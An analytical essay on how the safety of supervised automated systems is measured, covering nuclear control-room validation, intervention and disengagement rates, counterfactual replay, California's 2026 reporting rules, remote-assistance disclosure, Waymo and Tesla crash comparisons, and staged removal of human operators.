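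The erroneous readings occurred on three flights, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. On the flight before the Indonesian crash, a different crew countered several movements and then used the cutout switches. The captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, switched the motor off again and completed the flight. The next crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches early, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and data from the last half minute suggest that they turned the motor back on.

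A test with all the warnings might have exposed the problem. But one of the three crews did recover, so a small test might have missed it by including only crews like that one. The NTSB objected that Boeing had not evaluated the combined effect of the warnings. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that it develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that no method was available to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design.

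Researchers can reduce this risk by introducing a fault at its source and letting the simulated systems produce the consequences. For the lane keeping car, they would feed the software a misleading camera image instead of turning the steering wheel themselves. The displays, sounds and steering would then behave much as they would in the real failure, as long as the simulator ran the car's own software or an accurate model of it.

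### Whole crews in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear control-room validation, which the NRC calls integrated system validation, is the fullest version of this method. Complete crews use the plant's procedures to work through scenarios in a simulator of the entire control room. The scenarios have time limits and other pass marks. The simulator includes controls the scenario does not require, because they may affect how people use the ones next to them. It also reproduces the room's lighting and noise and any delays in the plant's data. Testers play the colleagues the crew would telephone, following scripts where they can. If a task takes place in a radioactive area, the scenario allows time for putting on protective clothing. The people who run the validation must have had no part in the design.

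Testers also measure the crew's workload and understanding of the plant's condition. A crew may meet every time limit while close to being overwhelmed, and a pass alone would not show this.

NuScale Power, an American reactor designer, used such tests to support its proposal for a smaller crew, with three licensed operators running 12 small reactors from one control room. Its *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) reports that in May 2019, two crews each completed three scenarios chosen for their heavy workload, and both met all the pass marks with time to spare.

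Six passes in six independent tests would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Here each crew took three of the tests, so the results were not independent, and counting each crew as a single observation raises the upper bound to 78%. The argument for the smaller crew therefore depends on how hard the scenarios were and how much time the crews had left. Outsiders can't easily judge the difficulty, because the public version of the report withholds even the scenarios' titles as proprietary.

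All six operators had also taken part in an earlier validation of the control room, which the NRC's guide advises against. Nobody had built the plant, so there were no experienced staff to recruit, and the operators did not know the new scenarios in advance. But they were probably more used to being tested on this equipment than an ordinary crew would be. The pass marks came partly from what the plant's designers had assumed operators could do. Meeting them is evidence that three people can do the required work in time, but not that they are as safe as a conventional crew.

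According to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its evaluation of the design, NuScale's simulator modelled all 12 reactors at once, but NuScale had no existing plant to compare it with. The NRC's staff accepted that basing the simulator on the current design helped ensure that the tested control room would match the one eventually built. But they could not compare the crews' performance with work in a real plant of the same design.

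Validation results can also go out of date when designers change the control room to fix the problems that validation reveals. In one audit, the NRC set out to ensure that such changes had not undermined the test results. The NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) recommends a series of coordinated tests during the design instead of relying on one at the end. Designers can then fix problems while changes are still cheap, but they have to decide how much an early test counts once the design has changed. O'Hara listed this as an open question, along with how many scenarios are enough and how to set pass marks for what operators understand as well as what they do.

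## What intervention rates measure

Once a system is working outside the simulator, its maker can count how often people step in. The count usually combines several kinds of event, some of which have little to do with danger, so a falling intervention rate doesn't by itself show that the system no longer needs a supervisor.

### Four events under one name

A car may ask its driver to take over because it has detected roadworks. A supervisor may take control because the car is passing close to a cyclist, without waiting to see whether the car will move over. A supervisor may also brake just in time to avoid a pedestrian the car has not detected. A remote helper may answer a question from the car. The Swedish news site etn.se reports that the tasks of Waymo's helpers range from checking whether the cabin is clean to deciding whether a car may pass an emergency vehicle.

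| Event | What the count depends on | Useful denominator |
|---|---|---|
| The system asks for help | How often it reaches its limits and detects them | Distance or hours under automation |
| The supervisor steps in from caution | The machine's behaviour, the supervisor's nerves and the company's instructions | Hours of supervision |
| The supervisor prevents a collision | How often the machine makes dangerous errors and the supervisor catches them | Distance, for a rate; all dangerous errors, for the share caught |
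| A remote helper answers a question | How often the system needs advice and how quickly the helper replies | Journeys, or requests sent |

Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 km with 200 interventions. In the first fleet, 150 are takeover requests, 48 are precautions and 2 prevent collisions. In the second, 60 are takeover requests, 100 are precautions and 40 prevent collisions. Both fleets have 2 interventions per 1,000 km, but people in the second had to prevent a collision 20 times as often.

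Making a car safer can raise its intervention rate. If engineers add software that detects errors in how the car identifies lane markings, the car will issue takeover requests in places where it used to fail without warning. Drivers who missed some of those failures will now respond to the requests, so the log will contain more interventions.

The fourth kind of event, a request for help, is especially easy to count in different ways. According to etn.se, Waymo's cars solve most of their problems themselves before the helper has time to answer. If a fleet sends 1,000 requests and helpers answer only 200 because the cars solve the other problems first, the company could truthfully report either number as the amount of help its cars need.

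In *Developing safety metrics for human-system interaction in heavy-duty automated vehicles*, Cosmin-Spanoche (2024) separates measures of transfers of control, alerts, incidents and fallback in automated lorries. She distinguishes lagging measures, such as deaths and injuries, from leading ones, which record events that could have led to harm. Interventions are attractive as a leading measure because they happen much more often than crashes, but they are useful only if a change in their number reflects a change in risk.

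### Why a low rate can mislead

The number of interventions in a log is roughly

(E × n × d) + c

where E is the number of errors the machine makes, n the share the supervisor notices and acts on, d the share of those that meet the company's definition of an intervention, and c the number of precautionary takeovers the company counts. A company that reports only the total can't show which of these has changed.

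Suppose one car makes 10 dangerous errors in 100,000 km and its supervisor catches 9. Another makes 20 over the same distance, but its supervisor catches only 8. The second car has the lower intervention rate, even though its supervisor missed 12 errors and the first car's supervisor missed one. An operator who watches television at the wheel, as the one in Tempe did, may therefore lower the company's intervention rate until there is a crash.

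Easy routes also lower the rate, because the machine makes fewer errors on them. A fleet that moves half its driving from city streets to quiet suburbs will probably need fewer interventions even if nobody changes the software. Analysts can correct for this by comparing rates within each type of road and time of day, as they do when they build a human benchmark.

A narrow definition of an intervention also lowers the reported rate. A company might leave out takeovers at the edge of the operating limits, or those its engineers later judge unnecessary. Both exclusions can be reasonable, but a company that adopts them halfway through a year will appear to improve.

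Publishing the rate can also change what supervisors do. If a company wants a low figure and tells its safety drivers to take over only when they are sure they must, the drivers will wait longer in doubtful situations. The rate will fall and the testing will become more dangerous.

### Longer takeovers reduce the count

A supervisor who keeps control for longer can lower the number of takeovers without any change in the machine. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in software for pavement delivery robots. The test used recorded video from 29 demanding scenes and deliberately inaccurate directions, and no live person took control. Five times a second, a program checked the robot's planned path and called for a takeover if the path overlapped an obstacle or strayed too far from the one a human operator had followed. The researchers assumed that the person would then keep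 control for a fixed time.

The table shows results for CityWalker, an existing navigation program retrained for comparison. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Length of each takeover | Takeovers per minute | Share of time under human control | Takeovers per minute of automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 59 | 19.6% | 73 |
| 1 second | 24 | 40.3% | 41 |
| 2 seconds | 17 | 54.5% | 36 |
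| 3 seconds | 12 | 60.7% | 32 |

There were 79% fewer takeovers when they were longest than when they were shortest, but the person did three times as much of the driving. The software was the same throughout. While a person is in control, the software can't make an error that calls for another takeover.

Dividing by automated time alone corrects only part of this, as the last column shows, probably because problems come in clusters. A robot at a broken kerb may need help five times in a row if the person hands back control immediately each time, but only once if the person steers it past the whole obstacle.

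These rates are far higher than a robot's would be in ordinary service, because the researchers chose difficult scenes and made the directions worse. But the same thing can happen in a car when a safety driver takes over before a complicated junction and drives through it by hand. The log records one intervention, and the company doesn't learn how many errors the car would have made there.

Reports should therefore give the share of time under human control alongside the number of interventions. Ma and colleagues reported both in a small trial on real pavements, with 16 routes totalling about 2.8 km. The program CityWalker needed 12% more emergency interventions per 100 metres than another program, NoMaD, but its operator was in control for about 50% more of the time. The intervention rate alone would have made the two programs look nearly equal.

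The share of time a person spends intervening is not enough by itself either, because one second of braking can prevent a fatal crash but adds almost nothing to that share.

### Replaying the scene without the person

To find out which interventions prevented a collision, analysts can use counterfactual replay, a simulation of what would have happened if the safety driver had not intervened. Suppose a test car travelling at 80 km/h starts to move into the next lane, where another car is 20 metres behind and travelling at 100 km/h. The safety driver steers back.

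The analysts first need a log of the scene. It should contain the positions and speeds of everyone nearby, the sensor data, the car's planned path and the software version.

They then return the simulated car to the moment before the safety driver touched the wheel and let the same version of the software continue without the intervention. This is difficult because the cameras recorded the road only from the path the car actually took. The simulator has to either generate new images for the path it did not take or give the software the positions of other road users directly. The second method is simpler, but it assumes that the software would have detected those road users.

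Next, the analysts simulate the other road users. The log records what the driver behind did after the test car moved back, which may have been nothing. If the test car had not moved back, that driver would probably have braked, so the simulation needs a model of how soon and how hard drivers brake.

The analysts can now count contacts and estimate their severity. The gap between the cars closes at 5.6 metres per second. If the driver behind brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a reaction time of t seconds, the distance needed is

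5.6 × t + 3.9 metres

The cars therefore touch only if the driver takes longer than about 2.9 seconds to react. A driver who never reacts hits the test car after 3.6 seconds at a speed difference of 20 km/h. That would probably damage the cars without seriously injuring anyone, whereas hitting a cyclist at the same speed difference could be much worse. The severity class has to reflect who is hit as well as the speed and direction of the impact.

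Finally, the analysts vary their assumptions. If the driver behind brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the limit falls from 2.9 to 2.2 seconds. The result also depends on the share of drivers who would take longer than the limit. If that share is 1%, the event counts as 0.01 of a collision, and 500 similar interventions would have prevented about 5 collisions. If it is 10%, they would have prevented about 50, so reporting only one of these figures hides a tenfold uncertainty.

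The earlier a safety driver intervenes, the harder it is to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, because everyone involved has more time to do something the model did not predict. Analysts have to simulate perhaps a second of traffic when the driver brakes at the last moment, but about six seconds when a more cautious driver acts five seconds earlier.

Waymo used the method in its 2020 report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues. The report covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of it with a safety driver on board. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Of these, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred in simulations of what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The rate is 3 per million miles for actual contacts alone and almost 8 with the simulated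 ones included. Waymo deserves credit for publishing contacts that nobody outside the company could have known about, but the higher rate depends on its own models of how people behave.

In 2021, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers applied a related method to fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. They reconstructed the crashes and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. This tests whether the software avoids crashes that people have had. It can't reveal kinds of error that only the software makes, but replaying interventions may.

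Replaying interventions in simulation can't correct for inattentive supervision, because analysts start from the log, which omits interventions the supervisor should have made but didn't. Letting a company use its simulations to decide which events to report is also risky, and California's current rules prohibit it for system failures.

### California's disengagement reports

California has been one of the main places for testing automated cars since a 2012 state law permitted it. For about a decade, companies had to report each year how often their test cars left automated mode. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines these disengagements as deactivations that occurred because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. For driverless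 cars, they were deactivations needed for the safety of the occupants or the public.

What safety required was a matter of judgement, so a cautious company could report more disengagements than a careless one with the same car. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) raised a different objection in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. It complained of "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and said it wanted to concentrate on events that matter for safety.

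A count of disengagements also gave a serious failure the same weight as a routine one. In October 2021, a rounding error shut down the software in a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. In a yearly total, this shutdown would count as one disengagement, and so would a test driver's early takeover because of a badly parked van.

The reports covered only test vehicles, not commercial services, and were poorly suited to driverless cars that stopped. According to the State Assembly's paper, such stoppages had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. In December 2025, for example, Waymo cars stopped in the road after a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic signals.

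The California DMV announced the replacement rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies no longer file disengagement reports. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* introduces four new monthly reports, starting 120 days after the rules came into force, which is 26 August 2026 if counted from the announcement.

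| Report | What companies must report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Errors the driver did not notice, and precautions without a malfunction |
| Immobilisations | Driverless vehicles stuck in a traffic lane until someone drives or retrieves them | Stops that end without either |
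| Hard braking | Braking by the system at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second | Failures to brake |
| Distance | Miles each vehicle drives in automated mode | The type of road |

According to the State Assembly, companies with commercial services also have to file these reports, except the one on hard braking.

Some of the new measures depend less on human judgement. A car's sensors can record hard braking whether or not a supervisor is paying attention, and the report must include what the system identified as the reason for braking. A fleet that often brakes hard without recognising an object may be causing rear-end crashes. But the crash in Tempe would not have appeared in this report, because the car slowed by only about 2 metres per second before the impact.

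Companies report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, but they report total distance on all public roads. A fleet that drives mostly on slower streets will therefore appear to brake hard less often per mile. To compare fleets fairly, analysts would need to know how far each one drove on the faster roads.

The California DMV requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a failure because its replay predicts that nothing would have happened. The report must include the time, the place and the cause in plain language. The rules don't list the software version as part of the report, although the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) asks for it on permit forms so that the department can track risks by version.

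The change also discards useful information. Precautionary takeovers were weak evidence about safety, but a sudden rise in them could show that supervisors had lost confidence in a new version. It also means no one can continue the old series to see whether test cars needed fewer interventions in 2027 than in 2025.

### The dispute over remote help

None of California's four reports counts how often remote helpers answer questions. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this figure. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

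The companies that gave a reason for withholding the figure cited commercial concerns. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called it "confidential business information". Etn.se reports that Waymo said it did not want competitors to know how mature its technology was. TechDaily says that Tesla left the question out of its letter, but Futurism quotes Tesla as writing in the letter that such information would reveal "highly sensitive trade secrets".

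Markey replied that the companies were hiding how autonomous their vehicles were, and that the public needed the figure to understand the risks. He was especially concerned about Tesla, because its remote staff may drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour. He also wrote to the federal road safety regulator about the refusals, and etn.se reports that he is working on a bill to require disclosure. According to Futurism, Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told *Wired* that companies withhold the figure because it would show how far they are from true autonomy.

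Markey is right that frequent help would weaken a claim of full autonomy, but what such help would show about safety is less clear. A car that stops and asks before passing an emergency vehicle may be safer than one that guesses. Help can also introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. To judge the risk, the public would need to know what the cars asked, how often the answers were wrong and what the cars did with them.

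A bare count could therefore mislead, which is a reason to publish it with definitions and a breakdown by type of request. A rival could learn a good deal from a monthly figure for each city, so the companies could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish broader totals. California's rules already let them mark parts of their submissions as confidential. Without any figures, outsiders can't check claims such as Waymo's that improvements have "materially reduced" requests for help (reported in Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need*).

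### A reporting template

A useful report would let readers distinguish changes in the machine from changes in the route, the supervisors and how interventions are counted. The last column describes an invented city fleet.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an intervention, with separate totals for the four kinds | 900 takeover requests, 300 precautions, 40 prevented collisions, 2,000 answers from remote helpers |
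| Exposure | Distance and hours under automation, and the share of time under human control | 400,000 km, 16,000 hours, 1.5% |
| Conditions | Distance by type of road, light and weather, and any change of route | 70% by day, 30% by night, no snow |
| Software version | Separate figures for each version | Version 4.2, March and April |
| Severity class | Likely outcome without the intervention, with a range for different assumptions | Of the 40, 31 with damage only, 8 with minor injury, 1 with serious injury; total between 25 and 60 |
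| Missed interventions | Dangerous errors on which nobody acted, and how the company looked for them | 2 found in a random 5% of recordings |

The last item takes the most work, because the company has to search recordings in which nothing seemed to happen. If reviewers find 2 missed errors in a random 5% of the driving, the best estimate is 40 missed errors in total. The supervisors in this fleet would then have caught only about half of the dangerous errors. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 145 missed errors, so the supervisors may have caught anywhere from just over 20% to nearly 90% of the dangerous errors. The company could narrow the range by reviewing more recordings, starting with those in which the car came unusually close to something.

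## Field trials and the gradual removal of the operator

While a supervisor is on board, a fleet's crash record reflects the combined performance of the car and the supervisor. Researchers can compare the car's own record with the human benchmark only after the supervisor leaves. So when a company decides whether to remove the supervisor, it doesn't yet have the most relevant evidence.

### How far a fleet has to drive

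The upper bound of 3 ÷ n from simulator studies has an equivalent for miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in E miles is e^(−λE). Setting this to 5% gives the bound:

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ E ≈ 3 ÷ E

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, lists the rates Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

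| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate is half the human rate will often fail the 275-million-mile test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death.

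Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of their time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive far enough to show that the cars were safe, and concluded that test driving alone could not show this in advance. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It drove those miles while running a service on public streets, so it could not have used them to decide whether to launch that service. The company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers even this distance too short.

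Peter Bishop of the consultancy Adelard proposed shortening the trials by counting crashes instead of deaths (*How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, 2016). He reasoned that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that stop many crashes from becoming fatal. He read RAND's graph as showing that counting crashes would take about a million miles of driving, which 100 cars could cover in a year.

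### Whether minor crashes predict deaths

Bishop's shortcut assumes that a machine's crashes are as likely to be fatal as a human driver's. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A fleet with half as many crashes would have half as many deaths only if it had the same mix of crashes.

Driverless cars have a quite different mix of crashes from human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes that American operators of automated vehicles reported from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, roughly a fifth to a half as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit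 the vehicle in front, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

A fleet's crash total may therefore depend heavily on how often other drivers run into it at low speed. Such a total is weak evidence about errors like the one in Tempe, where the software failed to detect that a pedestrian was crossing the road. Minor crashes are better evidence about deaths when analysts compare the same kind of crash at several levels of severity. If a fleet has 80% fewer pedestrian injuries and 80% fewer serious ones, analysts can reasonably expect fewer pedestrian deaths, though they can't be certain.

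### Comparing a fleet with its benchmark

Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes where the human benchmark predicts 60, a ratio of 0.33. The 95% confidence interval for the true average number of crashes is 12.2 to 30.9, so the interval for the ratio is 0.20 to 0.52.

This treats the 60 as exact. If the benchmark has a standard error of 20%, its own 95% range is about 41 to 89. The two errors combine on a logarithmic scale:

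standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/20 + 0.20²) = 0.30

The interval widens to between 0.19 and 0.60. More driving reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the fleet's own count. If the ratio stayed at 0.33, even unlimited mileage would leave an interval of 0.23 to 0.49.

Waymo's crash rate can be reliably compared with that of human drivers even though people drive billions of miles in the same cities and Waymo has driven far fewer. Waymo gives the example of its 34 crashes that set off an airbag in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below its human benchmark. The confidence interval around the 71% hardly changes whether the human drivers covered 100 million miles or trillions, because almost all of the chance error comes from Waymo's 34 crashes. However, even a large benchmark can be wrong for other reasons, such as describing different streets from the ones Waymo drives on.

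### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate, though its own researchers did so first. As Jang recounts, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

The newest comparison from outside the company is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a paper from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies report scrapes that nobody would normally mention to the police, so the researchers had to account for these. They reduced 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash. For each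 of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

The human benchmark was the rate of police-reported crashes in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo drove 50 million miles and people drove 222 billion. Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there, instead of pooling the cities, lowers the predicted number of human crashes from 203 to 192 and changes the estimated reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

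The next table sets these results beside those on Waymo's data page. The rates are per million miles, with Waymo's first.

| Outcome | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Waymo, 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crash a person would report | 1.28 against 4.06 (68% lower) | Not among the main results |
| Any injury | 0.28 against 1.49 (81% lower) | 0.67 against 3.77 (82% lower) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | Not compared | 0.29 against 1.61 (82% lower) |
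| Serious injury or death | Not compared | 0.01 against 0.21 (95% lower) |
| Death | 0 against 0.02 | Not compared |

Waymo's result for serious injuries and deaths comes from about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The absence of deaths in the IIHS study is much weaker evidence. Human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about a third of the time.

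The reduction also depends on the type of crash. On Waymo's page, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96% below the benchmark and pedestrian injuries are 93% below it, but rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval around that estimate includes no difference.

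### How far the comparison can be trusted

In San Francisco, the comparison between Waymo and human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes, and the same correction would raise the IIHS figure to about 1.9. This correction almost exactly explains the difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Most of the remaining difference in San Francisco probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, whereas the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but only about 64% below the corrected IIHS figure, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

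The IIHS researchers also had to judge which incidents a person would have reported, and they rejected 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents. They could have been too lenient, but 139 of those rejections would have to be wrong for Waymo's rate to match that of human drivers.

A more serious worry is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model classify the same kind of reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other party, but the model classified only 7 that way, apparently because it followed the company's wording. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they had the same text. Both studies also depend on Waymo's crash reports, and Teoh and colleagues depend on its mileage data as well.

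Many robotaxis crash with nobody inside, which makes injuries less likely. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. In Jang's data, 66% of crashes with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of those where the driverless car was occupied. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between human and driverless crashes. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off in empty cars too. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the lower injury rate per mile.

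Crashes involving empty cars injure fewer people, which is a real benefit unless the service adds traffic. At 18% of the human injury crash rate, Waymo would have to drive more than about 5.5 miles for each mile of human driving it replaced to cause more injury crashes overall. Its claim that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes does not follow from its results. Any driving that replaced a train journey would add some risk.

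Newer cars could also explain part of the advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Waymo's researchers took part in that study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

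Other differences are harder to remove. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day. This probably doesn't favour Waymo, since 41% of its crashes were in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, and Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night. Both benchmarks also cover all drivers, so neither study shows how Waymo compares with careful, competent ones.

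In *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo told Claims Journal that the IIHS study confirmed its earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes. Insurers are more cautious. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American insurers' association, wants data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses before its members price automated miles differently. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, complains that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers. Hughes is right, and the IIHS researchers agree, but the advantage remains after every correction that anyone has been able to calculate, though the finding applies only to Waymo in the cities and on the roads studied.

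### Why Tesla's record supports less

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor on board. Jacobs' *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* says the company reported nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November. By mid-January 2026, the total had reached 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers* compares this rate with Tesla's claim that the average American has a minor crash every 229,000 miles, and concludes that the robotaxis crash about four times as often.

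This comparison is unfair to Tesla. Companies had to report minor contacts that most drivers would never report. The same method would make Waymo, which the article says had one crash every 98,000 miles, look more than twice as dangerous as the average driver. And with only 14 crashes, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, a range that includes Waymo's.

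But Tesla can't claim from this record that its cars are safer than people either. The mileage is an outside estimate, and the monitors may have prevented crashes that would otherwise be in the count. Tesla also had its crash descriptions redacted for months, so nobody could apply the IIHS method to them. In December it revised one July 2025 report to show that someone had gone to hospital. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes what the unredacted reports contain, including two crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

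The latest figures have the same problem. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in the two months after Tesla launched a service with its fully autonomous Cybercab. We can't judge the service's safety from that number without knowing how far the cars drove and how severe the crashes were. The pseudonymous commentator Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculates from federal filings that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. The company should explain such a rise, but it may be due to chance, since the counts are small, or to harder routes.

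### Removing the operator in stages

A supervisor in the driver's seat can steer, brake and accelerate, but one in the passenger seat can usually do little more than stop the car. People in a following car can warn other traffic and recover a stranded vehicle, and may be able to order a stop by radio, but they will seldom prevent a collision in the last second. A remote helper who only answers questions cannot prevent one. Before each step, the company needs to know how many of the errors it has seen would have ended in a crash if people could have intervened only in the ways the next stage allows. It can estimate this by replaying interventions in simulation, as Waymo did in 2020.

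| Stage | Evidence needed to go further | Reason to stop | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor in the driver's seat | Actual and replayed crashes clearly below the benchmark, with a search for missed errors | More dangerous errors than a preset limit, or a supervisor who isn't watching | Replay old errors, then drive new supervised miles |
| Supervisor in the passenger seat | No dangerous error that only steering could have corrected | A crash, or a stop in a dangerous place | Repeat the tests of any changed steering or braking |
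| Following car | The car reaches a safe state by itself in planted failures | The car drives on after a fault or a collision | Repeat the planted failures |
| Remote help only | Crash rates by severity, for as long as the service runs | A rate above the limit, or one grave crash that could happen again | Give it to part of the fleet and compare both versions on the same streets |

The distance needed at the first stage depends on how much safer the system is than human drivers. If the benchmark for human drivers is 4 crashes per million miles, close to the IIHS figure, they would be expected to have 8 crashes in 2 million miles. The company could then show a lower rate, at 95% confidence, only if its actual and replayed crashes totaled no more than 2. A system with half the human rate would pass just 24% of the time. Over 10 million miles, the expected number is 40 and the limit is 27, and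 the same system would pass 95% of the time. Small companies may not be able to afford a trial that long. They could count milder events instead, but that brings back the doubt about whether those events predict serious harm.

The company should set the stopping rule before it removes any operators, because it is easy to explain away each bad month. Suppose the rule halts the service after 9 or more crashes in any block of a million miles. A fleet that crashes at the benchmark rate of 4 per million miles has a 2% chance of being halted in each block, and one with twice that rate has a 41% chance. Over five blocks, the chances rise to 10% and 93%. The rule would usually halt the more dangerous fleet, but perhaps only after dozens of crashes.

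For this reason, some events should stop a service even if they happen only once. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along the road after another vehicle threw the person into its path. Teoh and colleagues count this among the crashes that ended driverless programmes. No crash rate would have revealed the fault as quickly. A person in the car would probably have known that somebody was underneath it, so the trial stage with a following car should include test collisions with dummies.

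### What earlier miles are worth after a change

An update can fix errors that showed up in the old software's record and introduce new ones. Suppose Waymo had replaced its software after the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, and the new version drove 2 million miles without a crash that a person would report. The upper bound on its crash rate would be 1.5 per million miles. That is well below the human rate of 4.06 but above the old version's 1.28, so the new version could be slightly worse than the old one, and 2 million miles would be too few to detect the difference.

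Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware versions, because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The IIHS figures support this. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall may be due to chance. Waymo adds that most of the miles are recent, and that researchers have long pooled data on different makers' emergency braking systems. Pooled miles can measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but they can't establish that the latest version is safe, for which Waymo relies on separate checks before each release.

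When an automated vehicle is modified, the relevance of its earlier safety record depends on what changed. A new voice for passenger announcements doesn't affect the record, but a new method of detecting pedestrians makes the old pedestrian record much less relevant. The record of the brakes remains useful in both cases.

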